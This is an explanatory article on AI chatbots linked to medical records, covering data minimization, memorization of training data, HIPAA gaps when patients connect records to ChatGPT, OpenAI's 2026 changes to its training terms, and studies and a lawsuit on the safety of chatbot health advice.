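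Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel argue that their system meets the principle of data minimization because it can retrieve only what the user may already see in Epic. This safeguard is necessary but weak, because a doctor may be entitled to open a patient's entire chart even though not every question requires all of it. The cap on documents limits the data further, although the team set it to fit the model's context window, not to protect privacy.

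The two laws also set different deadlines for reporting breaches. European hospitals normally have 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of a breach. HIPAA requires a company to inform the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The OpenAI template calls for prompt reports but sets no deadline, so a hospital that wants to know within a day or two should ask for one.

### The least data or the whole chart

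Saint-Luc's pilot shows how answers can suffer when a model receives only a small selection of the record. Its limit of 50,000 characters is roughly 12,500 tokens, about a tenth of the 120,000 that most ChatEHR queries exceeded. The pilot's physicians gave omissions as their most common reason for a bad rating. One noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but not pathology, and another that it lacked the patient's cancer history. Poor indexing, not the character limit, caused the pathology gap, but it also left information out of the answer.

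The basic data that the assistant always receives do not include laboratory results or information about catheters. It could therefore answer a question about the woman's enoxaparin properly only if the selected documents included her creatinine level and the presence of her epidural catheter.

Hospitals have several ways to reduce the conflict:

- **Match the data to the task.** A tool that drafts appointment reminders needs a name and a date. A tool that advises on blood thinners needs laboratory results, medicines, allergies and lines.
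- **Select locally.** A model inside the hospital can search the entire chart and send only the relevant entries to a stronger outside model. But if the local model misses the catheter, the outside model can't find it.
- **Remove the patient's identity.** Penda Health does this before it sends a visit to GPT-4o. It works less well for long histories, because a rare disease, an unusual operation and a few dates can identify someone without a name.
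- **Keep the data for less time.** This reduces the damage from a breach without hiding anything from the model.

A short patient summary may be enough for general health questions, as in Google's comparison. For treatment decisions, the risk of leaving out an important fact is greater, so it makes more sense to give the model broad access to the chart while strictly limiting who can ask questions, where the text goes and how long anyone keeps it.

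### Training on records and reading them

A model trained on patient records can also reveal data through memorization, which means repeating passages from its training data word for word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, and some passages can leave a strong enough trace for the model to reproduce them later. Reading a chart to answer a question does not change those numbers. The chart stays in the context window for that conversation, and the model cannot repeat it to the next user unless the software supplies it again from a log or a memory feature.

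*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) is the classic demonstration that someone with access only to a model's output can recover real personal data from its training text. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on ordinary web pages, to generate a large amount of text, and picked out 1,800 passages that it might have memorized. Of these, 604 (about a third) were word-for-word copies from the training data, and some contained private individuals' names and contact details. The researchers chose passages that were likely to be copies, so this figure is not the share of its training data that the model reproduced.

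In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on intensive care notes with invented patient names inserted. They could not recover meaningful links between the names and the patients' conditions using simple methods, but they warned that stronger attacks might. BERT is designed to fill in missing words, which makes it harder to extract text from than models designed to write long passages.

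*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested newer models that generate text, including some further trained on more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. The models memorized more than studies of general text had reported. Much of this was harmless, such as standard medical knowledge or template wording, but some was sensitive clinical content. A hospital should therefore treat a model trained on its records as confidential, much like the records themselves, and test what the model repeats before sharing it.

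OpenAI's promise not to train on hospital content removes this risk for the Epic link. But a hospital with its own server, like Saint-Luc's, can train models on its patients' records whenever its own rules allow. If it then shared such a model with another hospital, the model could carry patient data with it, even if no one sent any charts.

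## Patients who connect their own records to chatbots

Patients in the United States can also connect a chatbot to their records themselves, without their hospital buying or approving anything. The woman with the leg clot could link her chart to ChatGPT, ask what a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL means and get a plain explanation within seconds. But HIPAA would probably not protect the copy of her chart that OpenAI received, and no doctor would see the answer before she acted on it.

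People shared health data with chatbots before they could connect their records. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) noted that some ChatGPT users upload blood test results and medical scans. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, more than 300 million people a week now ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January 2026. Connecting records saves them from uploading documents one at a time and gives the model a longer history.

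### How the link works

OpenAI began opening the feature, Health in ChatGPT, to US adults on July 23, 2026, including those on the free plan. Patients can link hospitals that use record software from Epic or Oracle Health, as well as the clinic chain One Medical, the blood-testing company Function Health and Apple's health app. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) and Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* describe most of the process:

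1. The patient opens Health in ChatGPT, picks a hospital or clinic and authorizes the link, normally by signing in to its patient portal.
2. b.well, a company that connects health data for consumers, fetches the record for OpenAI.
3. The patient reviews the list of conditions and medicines, removes those that no longer apply and adds anything missing, such as family history.
4. When a question calls for the record, ChatGPT asks for permission to use it. The patient can agree once or allow it always.
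5. The model answers from the relevant entries and whatever the patient has typed.

The review in step 3 lets patients correct errors, but they can also remove something important. The woman might delete an old heparin reaction because she recovered from it, and the model would be less likely to flag her enoxaparin as a risk. Editing the list in ChatGPT doesn't correct the hospital's record, so she would still have to tell her doctor about a real mistake.

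If a patient disconnects her hospital from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the fetched data within 30 days. Facts that ChatGPT repeated in its answers stay in her chat history until she deletes those chats.

### Where US health privacy law stops

The 21st Century Cures Act gives patients the right to move their records into outside applications. Paubox points out that exercising this right also takes the data outside HIPAA. HIPAA generally doesn't apply to a company that receives a chart from the patient, because the company is working for the patient, not for a hospital or insurer.

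OpenAI can therefore hold the same chart under two sets of rules, depending on who sent it.

| | ChatGPT for Healthcare | Health in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who connects the record | The hospital | The patient |
| Whether HIPAA binds OpenAI | Yes, through a business associate agreement | Generally not |
| Whether OpenAI trains on chats | No | Yes, unless the user turns it off |
| How long OpenAI keeps chats | As long as the contract lasts, unless the hospital sets a shorter period or a user deletes them | Until the user deletes them |
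| Who sees the answer first | Hospital staff | The patient |

In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the privacy group (unrelated to the record vendor Epic), warned that sharing records with ChatGPT removes their HIPAA protection. Only the shared copy loses protection, and the hospital must still protect the original.

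The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can still act against a company that breaks its published privacy promises. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires companies that offer personal health records outside HIPAA to tell users about a breach. The rule plausibly covers a chatbot that collects a patient's records from several hospitals.

OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) also acknowledges that some of the data may fall under Washington's My Health My Data Act and Nevada's consumer health data law. Both laws limit what a company may collect without consent and let people have their data deleted. Washington also lets individuals sue, while in Nevada only the state can enforce the law.

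Patients in other states have less protection. A critic quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* said that each company sets its own rules for how it collects, uses, shares and stores health data. The FTC can hold a company to those rules, but the company can change them. Geoghegan warned in January that OpenAI could change its terms at any time.

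### How OpenAI changed its terms

OpenAI changed how patients could connect health records to ChatGPT twice in 2026. In January, it offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of users as a separate space inside ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Ordinary chats could not use the records, files or memories stored there.

Early users had more than 70% of their ChatGPT health conversations outside the space, so in July OpenAI let the model use linked records in any chat, with the patient's permission. This is convenient for someone who wants a recipe that suits a food allergy, but it weakened a separation that privacy advocates had considered crucial. Patients who choose "always allow" will no longer get a prompt before ChatGPT uses their records.

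The second change, in November, concerned training.

| | January 7 | July 23 | November 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the linked records themselves | No | No | No |
| Training on chats that use them | No | No, whatever the user's setting | Yes, unless the user turns it off |
| Memories from these chats | Stay in the separate space | Can influence other chats | Can influence other chats |

In July, OpenAI promised not to train on chats that used linked records "regardless of the model-training setting" a user chose. Less than four months later, its privacy notice allowed training on those chats and on content derived from them, depending on that setting. OpenAI says it aims to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. Seugling cites a Becker's Hospital Review report that also describes the change as a reversal.

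The setting is called "Improve the model for everyone" and is under Data Controls. According to Seugling, it is on by default for personal accounts and covers all of a user's chats, not only those about health. A patient who linked a record in July because of the earlier promise would therefore have to learn of the change and act on it. In its notice, OpenAI commits to publishing an updated version but says only that it "may" email users about important changes.

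OpenAI still excludes the linked records from training, but this protects patients less than it seems to, because OpenAI may train on chats that repeat what the records say. If the woman asks about her kidneys, for example, ChatGPT might reply that her creatinine rose from 0.8 to 1.6 and that she once reacted to heparin. OpenAI would not train on the records themselves, but it could train on the reply, which contains the same facts. Answers that draw on more of the record also put more of it into the chat.

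OpenAI says it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. This lowers but does not eliminate the risk that a model will repeat a patient's details to someone else, and deleting a chat cannot easily undo earlier training. The notice also allows OpenAI to share data with its service providers, in a sale of the business or when the law requires it. OpenAI says it does not sell users' data or use linked records to target ads.

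### Terms at other companies

OpenAI's new default for health chats matches common practice. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out.

When Anthropic let paying US subscribers link their records to its chatbot, Claude, in January 2026, it said it did not train models on users' health data. If that still holds, Claude's terms are better for privacy than ChatGPT's. But OpenAI made a similar promise at its own launch, so patients should check a company's current privacy notice and their own settings before linking their records.

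If a chatbot company also provides medical care, HIPAA could apply to the records it keeps as a provider. Verily, which describes itself as both a care company and a technology company, argues in *Is your AI fit for healthcare?* (2026) that general models can help people organize scattered medical information but that patients need clinically informed guidance. Verily has a commercial interest in that argument. Patients concerned about privacy can ask such a company whether HIPAA covers its chatbot or only visits with its clinicians.

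### Evidence that the answers help

One early user told OpenAI that ChatGPT had turned a scattered history of diagnoses, scans and surgery notes into a clear timeline to share with a physical therapist. Ashley Alexander, who heads health products at OpenAI, told reporters that the average US appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and that patients often have to make sense of fragmented information alone.

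OpenAI's evidence on safety comes mainly from its own tests. Alexander said that its latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. Even error rates this low add up with so many users. If 1% of the 300 million people who ask about health each week had an emergency, and the model missed 1% of those, then:

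300,000,000 × 1% × 1% = 30,000 missed emergencies a week

The true number could be far higher or lower, because nobody knows how many users have an emergency or how closely the test cases resemble their questions. Patients may also leave out an important symptom, and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* notes that the quality of a chatbot's answer depends heavily on the question. A linked record can supply a diagnosis the patient leaves out, but it won't include symptoms that have just started, such as chest pain that began an hour ago.

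The most extensive research on this kind of assistant comes from Google. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype in which a coordinating program divides each question among three agents. One writes and runs code to analyze the user's data, one interprets the results using medical knowledge, and one acts as a health coach. For a question about poor sleep, the first might calculate the user's average sleep, the second compare it with the recommended amount, and the third help set a bedtime.

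The division makes sense because language models are unreliable with long series of measurements. *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, the later version in *Nature*, also mentions this weakness. Code can calculate an average heart rate exactly, and the model can then explain it.

The data were Fitbit measurements, questionnaires and blood test results from 1,165 people. The researchers tested the agents on ten tasks, and health experts and ordinary users spent about 1,100 hours judging the results. In the tests of the whole system, 20 users and five health coaches rated conversations about personal health goals for 50 profiles.

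Diaz (2026) reports in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that the agent outperformed Gemini, Google's general model, on personal health tasks, but that 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. That rate is high for a tool that patients might use alone. The agent's 2025 version ran on Gemini 2.0, which is far behind current models, so a new version would probably do better.

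The data also include blood tests but lack the years of clinicians' notes in a hospital chart, so the study provides little evidence about whether such an agent would find an epidural catheter in a chart or work out why a cardiologist prescribed clopidogrel. Google's separate comparison of answers with and without patients' records did include notes. The records made answers more helpful but not significantly safer.

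*Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes MedEduChat, a chatbot that answers prostate cancer patients' questions and is linked to their charts. Fifteen Mayo Clinic patients whose cancer had not spread used it between May 2024 and April 2025. Their average score for health confidence rose from 9.9 to 13.9.

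The study had no control group, so it can't show that MedEduChat caused the increase in confidence. Patients might also have gained confidence from a leaflet, a talk with a nurse or the attention of taking part in a study. A fluent but wrong answer could also raise confidence, so the increase doesn't show that patients understood more.

Three clinicians read the conversations and rated the answers on a scale up to 3.

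| Quality of the answers | Average rating out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.9 |
| Completeness | 2.7 |
| Safety | 2.7 |
| Personalization | 2.3 |

Personalization scored lowest, although it is the main reason for linking a chatbot to a patient's record. The ratings are encouraging for a tool that explains one disease, but 15 patients are too few to reveal uncommon but dangerous errors. MedEduChat also belongs to the clinic that treats its users. People who link their charts to a consumer chatbot can ask it about any disease, and the company that runs it has no role in their care.

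### Answers that go straight to the patient

A Florida man is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice in 2025 that delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The suit also accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He and the nonprofit helping him have asked the court to stop ChatGPT's health feature until independent evaluators find it safe.

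These are allegations about events that took place before patients could link their records, so they can't show whether linking makes such mistakes more or less likely. Alexander replied that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the matter and could keep a useful tool from people with little access to care. OpenAI also says ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

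That limit is hard to maintain once the model has a patient's medicines and test results. If the woman asks whether her enoxaparin dose is right and her linked record has only last year's creatinine, the model could recommend twice the correct daily dose. A hospital doctor or pharmacist might catch the mistake before she got a second injection, but at home she has the syringes and could double the dose herself.

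Without a chatbot, though, she might not ask anyone. She may not know that her kidney function affects her dose, or that an ordinary anti-inflammatory painkiller could make her bleed. A chatbot with her medicine list could warn her about the painkiller when she is thinking of taking one and her doctor isn't there.

In Scientific American's *OpenAI Would Like You to Share Your Health Data*, Peter Chang, a radiology and computer science professor at the University of California, Irvine, calls ChatGPT Health a step in the right direction. He advises people to treat its answers as a starting point for learning more, not as instructions. For the woman, that could mean asking the chatbot to explain her creatinine result and list questions for her next appointment, but calling her doctor or pharmacist before she changes a dose.

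Developers could build the same distinction into the product. A chatbot could explain results freely, show the date of every value it used, and direct the patient to a clinician whenever an answer would mean starting, stopping or changing a medicine. These steps should not delay urgent advice. If the woman reported sudden breathlessness, the chatbot should tell her to call an ambulance, whatever her record contained.
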